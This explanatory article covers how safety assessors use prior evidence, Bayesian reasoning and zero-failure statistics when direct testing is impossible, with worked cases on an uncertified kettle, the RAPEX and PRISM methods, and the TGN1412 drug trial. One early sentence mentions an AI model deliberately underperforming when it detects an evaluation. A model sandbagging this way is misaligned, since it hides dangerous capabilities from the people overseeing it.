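# Using prior evidence in safety assessment when standard physical tests are unavailable

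## What counts as evidence before a test, and how it is weighed

Safety assessors judge how likely a system, such as a drug, an aircraft, a power station or a piece of software, is to cause harm, and how bad the harm could be, before people come to depend on it. They prefer to test the system under realistic or harsher conditions and count the failures, but they often have to decide before anyone can run the test. They then rely on prior evidence, which is everything known that bears on a system's safety before that system has gone through the relevant test. It includes the record of similar systems, results from components, scientific theory and expert judgement.

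A ban can rule out a test. The United States stopped exploding nuclear warheads in tests in 1992, and its weapons laboratories then had to vouch for the stockpile by other means. Ethics can also rule out a test, since doctors may not poison volunteers to find a new drug's toxic dose. Other tests would cost too much or take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated at NASA that flight software that met its reliability target would run on a single test unit for more than a million years, on average, before it first failed. Some tests could cause the harm they are meant to assess. If physicists fear that a new particle collider could set off a catastrophe, they cannot safely find out by switching it on. For some properties, no valid test exists. If an AI model can deliberately underperform when it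 detects an evaluation, a low score does not show that it lacks a dangerous skill.

### Four levels of access to the system

How useful prior evidence is depends on how much access assessors have to the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) defines "epistemic access" as the means by which someone can evaluate a claim in time to inform the decision, and distinguishes four situations.

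| Situation | Evidence that remains | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists and assessors can test it directly | Measurements, tests and operating experience of this system | The answer itself, within a stated tolerance |
| The system exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively, because its surroundings are open-ended, its behaviour adapts or its failures are rare | Tests within the range tried, plus similar systems, components and earlier operation | Part of the answer, with the remaining doubt stated |
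| Nobody has built the system yet, but it is of a known kind | Predecessors and analogues, component results, mature theory, established engineering practice | Whether the argument is reasonable, given precedent and theory |
| The system is unprecedented in kind | Analogy, base rates of comparable transitions, structural and theoretical argument | The quality of the reasoning, as in peer review |

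An analogue here is another system, population or natural process whose record serves as evidence about the one under assessment.

Some evidence is available even in the bottom row, but because nobody has built the machine, the evidence supports a theory or a simplified model instead of measuring the machine directly. Claims about the machine then rest on the theory, which gives opponents more steps in the argument to dispute. Barrett and colleagues place most new safety-critical engineering in the row for systems of a known kind, and they point out that licensing authorities routinely make grave decisions about such systems. Their example of an unprecedented system is the artificial superintelligence described in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers can move a system up the table by adding controls around an unfamiliar component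 or by deploying the system gradually and learning as they go.

The weight given to evidence from earlier products depends largely on whether the new product is of the same kind, which is a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe two separate sources of error in any forecast from earlier products. The sample of earlier products may be too small to represent the whole population, or the new product may not belong to that population. They found no convincing measure of similarity for software. For example, nobody could quantify how similar an automatic landing system is to a fly-by-wire system, in which computers relay the pilot's commands.

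Component results and theory also have gaps. Calculating a system's reliability from its parts requires assuming that the parts interact as the designer planned, so the result leaves out many design mistakes. A mathematical proof about a program applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate.

### Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

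Since all of this evidence is imperfect, assessors need a rule for how far each piece should move an opinion. Bayes' theorem supplies one, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The theorem then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe opinion about a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

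*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a case from Smith's own family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. The test is positive for 99.9% of babies who have it and, on the best estimate, for one in 14,000 of those who do not. A positive result is therefore about 13,990 times as probable for a baby with the disorder as for one without it (0.999 × 14,000). This likelihood ratio turns prior odds of 1 to 249,999 into posterior odds of about 1 to 18, a probability of 5.3%. Because the disorder is so rare, the baby was still very probably healthy.

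Strong evidence can thus leave a claim improbable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a claim can also be probable on weak evidence, since a high posterior probability may only reflect a high prior. (Safety cases are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.) To judge a piece of evidence, one has to look at how much it changes the probability of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recount that the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on measures of this change during the Second World War. Good used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which allows the values for independent pieces of evidence to be added instead of multiplied. Bloomfield and Rushby do not advise assessors to put numbers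 on most evidence, but they think that informally rating the probabilities "low", "medium" or "high" already helps a good deal.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is reliable only when the pieces of evidence are independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose two reviewers examine a design, and each would write a favourable report with probability 50% if the design is safe and 10% if it is not. Each favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the reviewers work independently, two favourable reports have a combined ratio of 25, and someone who began at even odds that the design is safe ends at 96%. If the second reviewer copies the first's favourable report, the copy is favourable whether or not the design is safe. Its ratio is therefore 1, and treating it as a new report would be double counting. The combined ratio stays at 5, and the probability stays at 83%.

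Partial copying weakens the evidence nearly as much as full copying. If the copying reviewer does honest work half the time, the extra report is favourable with probability 75% when the design is safe and 55% when it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 instead of 5.

Assessors can weigh a new item of evidence by asking how probable it is given the evidence they already have. The algebra in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* shows that a new item adds most support when it would be improbable given the earlier evidence alone but probable if the claim is also true. The paper's example is a claim that monitoring would catch new kinds of cyberattack, supported by watching criminal chat groups and by sharing reports between company security teams. These count as two sources only to the extent that each finds attacks the other misses.

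Separate authorship does not guarantee independence either. Some engineers have had several teams write their own versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review, using several versions improved reliability, but by far less than if the versions had failed independently. The inputs on which one team's version fails are often hard ones, so the other teams' versions tend to fail on them too.

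### Priors as earlier trials

The false-positive rate of one in 14,000 in the screening case came partly from judgement and partly from data. To combine them, Winkler and his co-authors needed a prior distribution, or prior, which gives the probability of each possible value of an unknown quantity before new data arrive. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to produce the posterior distribution, or posterior, which gives the updated probabilities.

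For an event that either happens or does not on each trial, statisticians often use a Beta distribution as the prior. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and carries the same weight as having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. If *n* real trials then produce *r* events, updating adds these counts to the imaginary ones, giving the posterior Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*).

After consulting medical experts, Winkler and colleagues chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 earlier tests. The programme had tested about 13,000 healthy babies with no false positive. Adding 0 to *a* and 13,000 to *b* gives Beta(1, 13,999), with a mean of one in 14,000. The larger the prior's *a* + *b*, the more data it takes to shift the estimate. Here the 1,000 imagined tests made up only a fourteenth of the total, so the real tests had much more influence on the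 result. When real trials come from an analogue, assessors often count each as less than one full trial, which is called discounting.

The same arithmetic limits how much a good track record can prove. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable product every time so far. Someone who starts with no opinion, represented by a Beta(1, 1) prior, and sees *n* successes in *n* projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short, even assuming that the next project is just like the others.

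### What a run without failures can show

Safety data often consist of no failures at all. Let *p* be the true chance of failure on each trial. The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the exact bound that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical trials. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). For ten trials, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*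 (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule but restricts it to more than 30 patients.

Whether a bound like this is cautious depends on the question. If the parents in the screening case had used the rule of three for the false-positive rate, 3/13,000, they would have put the chance that their daughter was ill at under 2% instead of 5.3%, because assuming more false positives makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness. Winkler and colleagues conclude that assessors should report the whole distribution and leave caution to the decision stage.

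The rule of three also shows how soon testing becomes impractical as the target failure rate falls. A common target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to an estimate cited by Littlewood and Strigini. Getting the 95% bound down to one in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing more units at once reduces the time, but not enough. Butler and Finelli, whose target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, found that 10,000 units running side by side would still need 114 years to produce a single expected failure, and testers can rarely afford more than ten units of such expensive equipment.

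Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion using Bayes' theorem. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for a time *t* without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further million is about one in a thousand. Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be removed first, while those that rarely cause failures remain. In one set of test records from a command and control system, after 40 failures the time spent testing was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had achieved. After 130 failures, it was 70 times that average.

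Computers are now fast enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this moves the limit on what testing can show, but it is then uncertain whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers right or wrong is reliable.

The prior has to supply whatever confidence testing cannot. In an example from the 1993 paper, an observer plans to test a system for only a thousand hours but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running a million hours before failure. To reach that conclusion, the observer must more or less believe it before testing starts. Such a belief needs a scientific basis, and later work on reactor protection software uses worst-case priors to try to limit how much of it an assessor must assume.

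### Probability and the weight behind it

A probability alone does not show how much evidence supports it. An engineer who knows nothing about a valve might give it a 50% chance of closing on command. She would give the same chance to a valve that has closed in 500 of 1,000 trials. If she began with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), for both valves and each then failed one additional trial, her estimate would drop to 33% for the unknown valve but fall by only 0.05 percentage points for the tested one. Before that additional trial, the central 95% of her probability distribution lay between 2.5% and 97.5% for the unknown valve, and between 47% and 53% for the tested valve.

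The economist John Maynard Keynes called this second quantity the weight of argument. Peden (2018) keeps that name because "weight of evidence" can also mean how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis, which Good's logarithm measures, or, in law, whether the evidence favors guilt or innocence. Weight in Keynes's sense matters to anyone deciding whether to act now or pay for more tests, because a single trial could change the decision about the unknown valve but almost certainly not about the tested one.

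Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. Aleatory uncertainty is variation from one device or occasion to the next, which more knowledge would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and better evidence could reduce it. Suppose long experience with an older design of emergency pump shows that each pump fails independently on one start in a thousand. A newer design either works perfectly or has a flaw that stops every pump, and engineers put the chance of the flaw at one in a thousand. The risk for the next start of a single pump is the same for both designs. If a thousand pumps are each started once, the older design will produce about one failure. The newer design will almost certainly produce none, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that every pump will fail. A spare pump of the same design therefore gives excellent protection with the older design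 but none with the newer, because the flaw would stop the spare too.

The line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is partly a choice. Following earlier work, Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller intends to adjust it by learning, and aleatory otherwise. According to Barrett and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty dominates when a system does not yet exist. It also applies to any stated failure rate. For example, an engineer may claim that a shutdown system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails the next time it is needed, is below one in 10,000. That figure describes aleatory variation, but how confident to be in the figure is an epistemic question. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini said they would stress this question more if they wrote the original paper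 again.

### The objection that priors are subjective

Critics of these methods object that a prior is somebody's opinion. Two competent assessors can start from different priors and reach different verdicts on the same data, and their verdicts differ more when data are scarce. Those opinions can also be biased. Bedford and colleagues summarise several biases found in research on expert elicitation, the use of structured procedures to turn experts' judgements into probabilities. Experts may have a stake in the answer, combine their own estimates incoherently, stay too close to an earlier figure, or overrate the kinds of accident they remember best.

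Using a "neutral" prior does not solve the problem when there have been no failures. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on medical scans, which 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. Several priors could be called neutral, and depending on which is used, the 95% bound ranges from almost zero to 1.8%. With only ten patients, the top of the range would be 24%. The neutral priors also assign a 50% probability to the agent harming more than half of all patients, which no doctor would believe of a drug about to be marketed.

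The standard reply is that assessors use priors whether or not they write them down, and that an unstated prior is harder to challenge. Fenton and Neil (2006), in *Comment*, describe this problem in novel safety-critical systems. Because data are scarce, practitioners borrow data, sometimes of uncertain origin, from other systems and combine them using an argument whose assumptions nobody can inspect. To use Bayesian methods, they have to state these assumptions. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) illustrates the benefit with case-study research. If an investigator counts one revealing memo as worth ten routine observations, a reader who doubts the ten can substitute another number and recalculate the result.

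The contrast agent example illustrates the reply, but it also exposes a weakness in the prior that Winkler and colleagues suggest. An older agent caused serious reactions in 15 patients per 10,000, so they suggest a prior for the new agent with that mean and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The fitted prior is Beta(0.042, 27.96), which carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients. After 167 real patients with no serious reactions, the mean falls from 0.15% to 0.022%. Yet if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Such an unremarkable result should hardly cut the estimate sevenfold, but it does because the prior puts most of its probability very close to zero. Readers can discover this because both parameters are published, and they can also try other priors. Winkler and colleagues varied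 the prior's strength from one patient to 5,000 while keeping its mean, and the 95% bound on the risk never rose above 0.4%.

That check works because 167 patients and a close analogue both constrain the answer. When a claim of a million hours without failure rests on a thousand hours of testing, assessors with different priors reach different conclusions, and the test data cannot show which of them is right.

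## A new kettle with no test results

Regulators of consumer products often have to judge an item that is already on sale. In the UK, officers learn of suspect products through injuries, complaints, news stories or border checks, and then decide whether to warn buyers, stop sales or order a recall. In *Product risk assessment*, Hunte, Neil and Fenton (2020) describe an imaginary case in which an uncertified electric kettle has reached the market, nobody has tested it, and nobody knows how many people own one. The fear is that a fault will start a fire and burn someone. Kettles are a familiar product, so the records of other models can serve as prior evidence.

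### Multiplying along an injury scenario

Authorities across the EU warn each other about dangerous products through a system called Safety Gate, formerly RAPEX. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2018) sets out a method for rating the risk. An assessor describes how the product could injure someone, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities together. Hunte and colleagues illustrate this with an axe. It breaks with probability 1/100, the flying part hits the user's body with probability 1/10, and it then hits the head with probability 1/10:

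1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The assessor also grades the injury from 1 (first aid is enough) to 4 (death or the loss of a limb), then uses a table to combine the probability and the grade into a risk level of low, medium, high or serious. Someone hit by the axe may need to visit an emergency department, so the injury is grade 2. With a probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, the risk level is on the border between low and medium.

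Assessors first need the chance that the kettle starts a fire during its lifetime, and they have no test results to estimate it from. Regulators can still assess such a product with RAPEX, although Hunte and colleagues conclude that they cannot. The European Commission expects that a product under assessment will usually not have caused an accident yet, and it directs assessors to the records of similar products and to experienced colleagues. If they still have no firm figure, they can try a lower and a higher value for each step and see whether the risk level changes. They also don't need the missing sales figure to rate the risk, because the method rates a single item and the number sold matters only in the later decision about what to do.

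RAPEX has no rule for turning the records of other kettles into a probability for this one. It also uses a single number for each step, so a guess looks the same as a measured frequency.

### How a Bayesian network works

Hunte and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network instead, which is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow means that the first node directly influences the second, usually as a cause, and the arrows may not form a loop. A node with no incoming arrow has a prior distribution. Every other node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When someone enters an observation at any node, software uses Bayes' theorem to update all the others, reasoning from effects to causes as well as from causes to effects.

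Hunte, Neil and Fenton (2021) give a three-node example in *A causal Bayesian network approach for consumer product safety and risk assessment*, a summary report for the UK regulator. The nodes represent whether a product has defects, whether anyone has tested it and whether anyone has found a defect. The prior probability of defects is 30%. Testers test 80% of defective products and 60% of sound ones. A test finds an existing defect 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm.

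Suppose nobody has found a defect. That would always be so for a sound product. For a defective one, it happens if nobody tested it (20%) or if a test missed the defect (80% × 20% = 16%), which makes 36% in all. The probability of defects therefore falls from 30% to 13%:

0.3 × 0.36 / (0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.13

If an officer then learns that a test took place, the figure drops to 10%. If she learns that there was no test, it rises to 18%, which is still below the original 30%. This is because these tables assume that testers are more likely to pick defective products, so not being tested is mild evidence against a defect. Someone who doubts that assumption can see it in the table and change it.

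Larger networks use the same rules. *Product safety idioms* (Hunte, Neil and Fenton, 2022) describes small, reusable fragments that assessors can combine into a network for a wide range of products, including those with no test data.

### The kettle, step by step

The kettle network starts with three similar kettles, which Hunte and colleagues assume showed one fire hazard in 2,000 to 2,500 uses in tests typical of normal use. Their published results are consistent with a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior. Updating that prior with one hazard in about 2,250 uses gives a mean of 2/2,252, or roughly 0.0009 hazards per use. The network then adjusts this figure for the manufacturer's record and for careless use.

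In the first of two scenarios, there are no reported injuries, but the manufacturer has traded for four years, comes from a country with a poor safety record for electrical appliances and has low customer ratings. In the second, there is one reported major injury, but the manufacturer has traded for more than 20 years, comes from a country with a very good record, has very high ratings and has made major improvements to the design.

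The remaining inputs are the same in both. An owner uses the kettle about 100 times. If a hazard occurs, a control prevents injury half the time; in the paper's example of a washing machine fire, the controls are a smoke alarm and an extinguisher. An uncontrolled hazard causes a major injury with probability 0.1 and a minor one with probability 0.2. Judging by sales of similar kettles, there are between 50,000 and 100,000 units.

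| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reported major injuries | 0 | 1 |
| Hazard per use | 0.001 | 0.00009 (as printed) |
| Hazard over about 100 uses | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| Major injury per kettle | 0.005 | 0.00004 |
| Minor injury per kettle | 0.01 | 0.00009 |
| Major injuries among all kettles | 375 | 1 |
| Minor injuries among all kettles | 750 | 6 |
| Risk level | Very high | Very low |
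| Recommendation | Intervene, for example by recall | No intervention |

The first column is easy to check by hand. A hazard probability of 0.001 per use gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1, over 100 uses. Multiplying by 0.5 for the control and 0.1 for the injury gives 0.005, and multiplying that by 75,000 kettles gives 375.

The second column contains an error. A hazard probability of 0.00009 per use would give 0.009 over 100 uses, ten times the printed 0.0009. The figures further down are all consistent with 0.0009. For example, 0.0009 × 0.5 × 0.2 gives the printed 0.00009 for a minor injury. The probability per use should therefore be 0.000009, and the preprint probably omits a zero.

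### One reported injury, or none

Oddly, the kettle that has burned someone is the one assessed as safe. Hunte and colleagues attribute this result to the prior and the network's information about the manufacturer, but the arithmetic suggests a different cause.

In the second scenario, they entered the one reported injury as the total number of major injuries among all the kettles sold. The evidence from the three similar kettles carries about as much weight as two major injuries among 400 kettles, which is the 0.005 of the first scenario. Adding one injury among 75,000 kettles gives 3/75,400, or 0.00004, which matches the printed figure. Doubling to include minor injuries gives the printed total of six. The manufacturer's reputation plays no part in this calculation, so it can have had very little influence on the result.

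They cannot have entered the first scenario's zero injuries in the same way. If they had, the estimate would have been 2/75,400, or 0.00003, which is lower than the estimate for the kettle with the injury. The recommendations are opposite almost entirely because they used the injury record in one scenario and left it out of the other.

The strength of the evidence from an absence of reports depends on how likely the regulator was to hear of an injury. If only one major injury in 100 reaches the regulator, having no reports from 75,000 kettles is about as strong as knowing that 750 kettles hurt nobody. The estimate becomes 2/(400 + 750) per kettle, or about 130 major injuries across all 75,000. The table repeats the calculation for other reporting rates, assuming that every kettle has already had its 100 uses.

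| Share of major injuries reported | Chance of no reports if 375 people were hurt | Estimated major injuries, given no reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69% | 316 |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 130 |
| 1 in 10 | Practically zero | 19 |

If the kettle has just gone on sale, a lack of reports is even weaker evidence that it is safe, because few of the injuries would have happened yet. But a single report should always make the assessor more worried. If one injury in 100 is reported, one report raises the estimate from 130 to about 195.

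Reporting rates for consumer products are hard to establish. *Assessment of the opportunities for increasing the availability of EU data*, a study of injury registers, notes that authorities must include known accidents in their RAPEX notifications but usually have no accident information. The European Commission therefore warns assessors not to assume that a product is low-risk because it has no accident history.

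In the same way, finding no faults is weaker evidence when the testing was poor. Fenton and Neil (2004), in *Combining evidence in risk analysis using Bayesian Networks*, consider a company buying a component for a critical system. With no information about the component, the estimated chance that it causes no safety failures in ten years is 48%. Learning that the supplier is very good raises this to 70%, even with heavy use. If the best possible testing finds no faults, the estimate rises above 95%. If the company then learns that the testing was very poor, the estimate falls back to roughly where it was before the test.

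### How far to trust the inputs

Hunte and colleagues invented the kettle's numbers to demonstrate the method, and some of them are implausible. At one fire hazard in 2,250 uses, a household that boiled its kettle three times a day would face one about every two years. The same household would reach 100 uses in about a month, so the 375 major injuries would all occur in about the first month of ownership.

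The small number of test uses also makes it hard to avoid recommending intervention. Even if the three similar kettles had shown no hazard in 2,250 uses, the uniform prior would lead to an estimate of more than 150 major injuries. A prior based on the fire record of kettles in general would help, but someone would have to collect that record.

Verbal ratings can matter more than the test data. In another of their examples, one hazard occurs in 2,000 test uses of a product. The hazard probability is 0.001 per use if the assessor rates the testing as typical of normal use, but 0.02 if the assessor rates it as poor. The size of this twentyfold increase depends on tables that experts filled in.

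Country of origin and reputation need more careful treatment as evidence than the example gives them. If appliances from some group of manufacturers catch fire more often, belonging to that group is evidence about a new kettle. But the likelihood ratio should then come from fire records, and Hunte and colleagues offer none for their ratings. The ratings may also count the same evidence twice, since a country's poor safety record and a company's short history could both reflect the same weak factory inspections. Customer satisfaction is less directly related to safety, since buyers can like how quickly a kettle boils without having checked the fuse in its plug.

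In two real UK cases, the fuse was the problem. A *Product Safety Report* on an electric kettle, model CZ-8520, records that the authorities rejected it at the border as a serious fire risk because the fuse was too small. A notice republished by Bromley Council describes another kettle, sold through Amazon, as a high fire risk because its fuse contained too little of the granular filler that the British standard requires. Neither finding depended on injury counts or an opinion about the manufacturer. If an officer can obtain one kettle and open the plug, the inspection is likely to be more useful than anything in the network about the manufacturer.

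Hunte and colleagues also try their method on a teddy bear whose eye can come off and injure a child who swallows it. They assume one hazard in 5,000 test uses and 20,000 bears sold. For a child who handles the bear 4,000 times in a year with no adult stepping in, the probability of a major injury is 0.07, or 1,387 injuries among all the bears. The example shows an advantage of using the whole distribution of the hazard probability instead of only its mean. Treating the mean of 0.0004 per use as a known value gives an 80% chance that the eye comes off during the year. Averaging over the distribution gives 69%, which matches the published result. This figure is lower because the true rate may well be below the mean, and a rate above the mean would add little to a chance that is already high.

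In the milder case, the child handles the bear only 200 times, and a parent steps in 80% of the time. The network now gives 35 major injuries, a risk between low and very low, and no recall. RAPEX rates the bear as a serious risk in both cases. Hunte and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their network also counting minor injuries, but counting more injuries cannot lower the estimated risk. The two methods must draw the line between risk levels in different places. Whether 35 children with blocked airways among 20,000 justify a recall is a value judgement, and that judgement is already built into the network's label of "low".

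This disagreement is hard to reconcile with the 2021 summary report's claim that the networks produce results similar to RAPEX for products with relevant data. Even agreement with RAPEX would be weak validation. A stronger test would compare the network's predictions with the injuries that products later caused, which is impossible for the kettle and the bear because they are invented. Shi (2025), who works at a standards institute in Shanghai, also finds advantages over the RAPEX table in *Application of Bayesian Networks in Consumer Product Safety and Risk Assessment*, but again from a simple illustrative case.

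Fenton and Neil disclose that they are directors of Agena, which sells software for building Bayesian networks, and that Agena helped fund the research along with the UK regulator. Readers can reproduce the kettle results with a pocket calculator, so the software is not in doubt. But the authors' commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence that the networks predict injuries better than simpler methods.

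### What the UK regulator asks for

The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) launched its own method in 2022 and revised it in *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024). PRISM keeps the injury scenario, the multiplied probabilities and the RAPEX table of risk levels. OPSS cites Hunte and colleagues several times but does not require a Bayesian network. It lists networks and PRISM as separate parts of its work on risk (OPSS, 2024).

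When data are missing, assessors must still estimate the probabilities. OPSS acknowledges that the assessors' own estimates will often be the main or only source, but it tells them to look first for test reports, complaints, recalls and earlier assessments of closely related products. They should also allow for how often people use the product. For example, a kettle exposes its owner to a possible electric shock far more often than a blender does. OPSS also warns that injury data cover only past injuries that someone has reported.

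PRISM also takes into account the number of items in use, which RAPEX left to a later stage. A second table raises the risk level for widely owned products, so an item with a low individual risk becomes a high risk if more than a million are in use. Assessors may estimate this number if they do not know it.

Officers then grade the uncertainty of the whole assessment as low, medium or high and explain why. Uncertainty is usually high for novel products with little relevant evidence. To find out whether it could change the risk level, officers vary the inputs within reasonable limits or work out how far an input would have to move to change the level. If the level could rise to serious, the precautionary principle may apply. It allows protective action before there is reliable evidence of the extent of the risk. If a quick first assessment already indicates a serious risk, officers should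 presume that action is needed and collect the missing information while they prepare it.

PRISM rates the first kettle a serious risk, given a probability of 0.005 and a major burn classed as a grade 3 injury. The rating for a single kettle would drop to high only if the probability fell more than fivefold, to below 1 in 1,000. The evidence from three other kettles is too limited to rule out a probability that low, so an officer would record high uncertainty alongside the serious rating. PRISM rates the second kettle, with a probability of 0.00004, a medium risk, whereas the network rated it "very low". If the burn could kill, the same probability would make it a high risk.

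## A new drug before and during its first trials in people

Nobody has taken a new drug before its first human trial, so the company developing it has to choose the first dose from experiments on animals and cells. Phase 1 trials then look for a safe range of doses in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and phase 2 and 3 trials test the drug in larger groups of patients. Each trial supplies prior evidence for the next, so assessors come to rely mainly on results from other people instead of results from other species.

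### Two routes to the first dose

The older method starts with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, called the no observed adverse effect level. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, summarises the procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2005. Toxicologists convert the animal dose to a human equivalent, usually in proportion to body surface area instead of weight, because small animals tend to clear drugs faster for their size. They use the most relevant species or, by default, the most sensitive one. Then they divide by a safety factor of ten or more and adjust the result based on the dose they expect to be active.

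The other route begins with the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, known as the MABEL. Pharmacologists estimate it from how tightly the drug binds its target and from the concentration at which human cells start to respond in the laboratory. The share of target receptors filled is roughly *C*/(*C* + *K*), where *C* is the drug's concentration in the blood and *K* is the concentration that fills half of the receptors.

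Sims, who worked on the second route for an industry taskforce, objects to relying on the first, asking, "Why start with the highest dose you think is safe?" She recommends calculating both.

### The TGN1412 trial

The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which are white blood cells that help direct the immune system. T cells normally need two signals to become active, one of them through CD28, but TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone. In rodents, similar antibodies mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain immune reactions, and TeGenero expected the same in people.

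That expectation was less well founded than it seemed. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), statisticians and doctors pointed out that most T cells carry CD28, so the drug's target did not explain why it should favour regulatory cells. They thought the failure to investigate this might be the root cause of what followed. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, warned more generally that unexpected toxicity is more likely when nobody knows in detail how a drug produces its useful effect.

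The review *TGN1412* reports that cynomolgus monkeys had tolerated 50 mg of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. Sims compares the dose TeGenero derived from this figure with the doses the second route would have given.

| Basis for the dose | Dose (mg/kg) |
|---|---|
| Highest dose without harm in monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent | 16 |
| After a tenfold safety factor | 1.6 |
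| After a 160-fold safety factor (the dose used) | 0.1 |
| Lowest concentration of the parent mouse antibody that made human T cells multiply | about 0.003 |
| About 10% of CD28 receptors filled | about 0.001 |

For a 70 kg man, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg, which gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar in 2.5 litres of blood plasma. TGN1412 fills half of the receptors at 1.88 nanomolar, so the first human dose would fill about 90% of them. Sims says 90% may be appropriate for a drug that blocks a receptor. For a drug that switches CD28 on, she suggests staying below 10%, which means a dose a hundred times smaller than the volunteers received. She made this calculation after the trial, but the experiment on human T cells dates from 2003.

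The plan's reviewers had considered the possibility of a cytokine storm, a runaway release of the proteins that immune cells use as signals. According to the Royal Statistical Society, an immunologist rated the risk as low but not zero in a letter on TeGenero's headed paper. The UK regulator's medical assessor called the balance of benefit and risk "favourable". Neither the assessor nor the ethics committee questioned how soon each volunteer would be dosed after the one before.

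The trial took place on 13 March 2006 in a private unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received TGN1412 and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who later treated the six men, describe what happened to them in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Staff gave the infusions ten minutes apart, starting at 8 a.m., and the sixth man received the drug at about 9 a.m. The first headaches began 50 minutes after infusion, so the staff had almost no chance to see a reaction in the first man before they dosed the last.

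The men's median level of TNF-α, an inflammatory protein, rose from 2.8 picograms per millilitre before the infusions to 1,760 after one hour and 4,676 after four. Blood pressure fell in all six men after about four hours, and they received their first steroids after five and a half. Under the protocol, blood samples went to a laboratory elsewhere, so the doctors did not have the results as the crisis developed. One man needed a ventilator 12 hours after his infusion. By 16 hours all six were in intensive care with failing lungs and kidneys and abnormal blood clotting.

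All six needed a form of dialysis, and all survived. The two sickest spent 11 and 21 days in intensive care, and one of them developed patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes. Wilkinson (2006) writes in *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* that fingers and toes had to be amputated. Regulators tested the same batch of the drug and found no contamination or manufacturing error.

### Why the monkeys were a poor analogue

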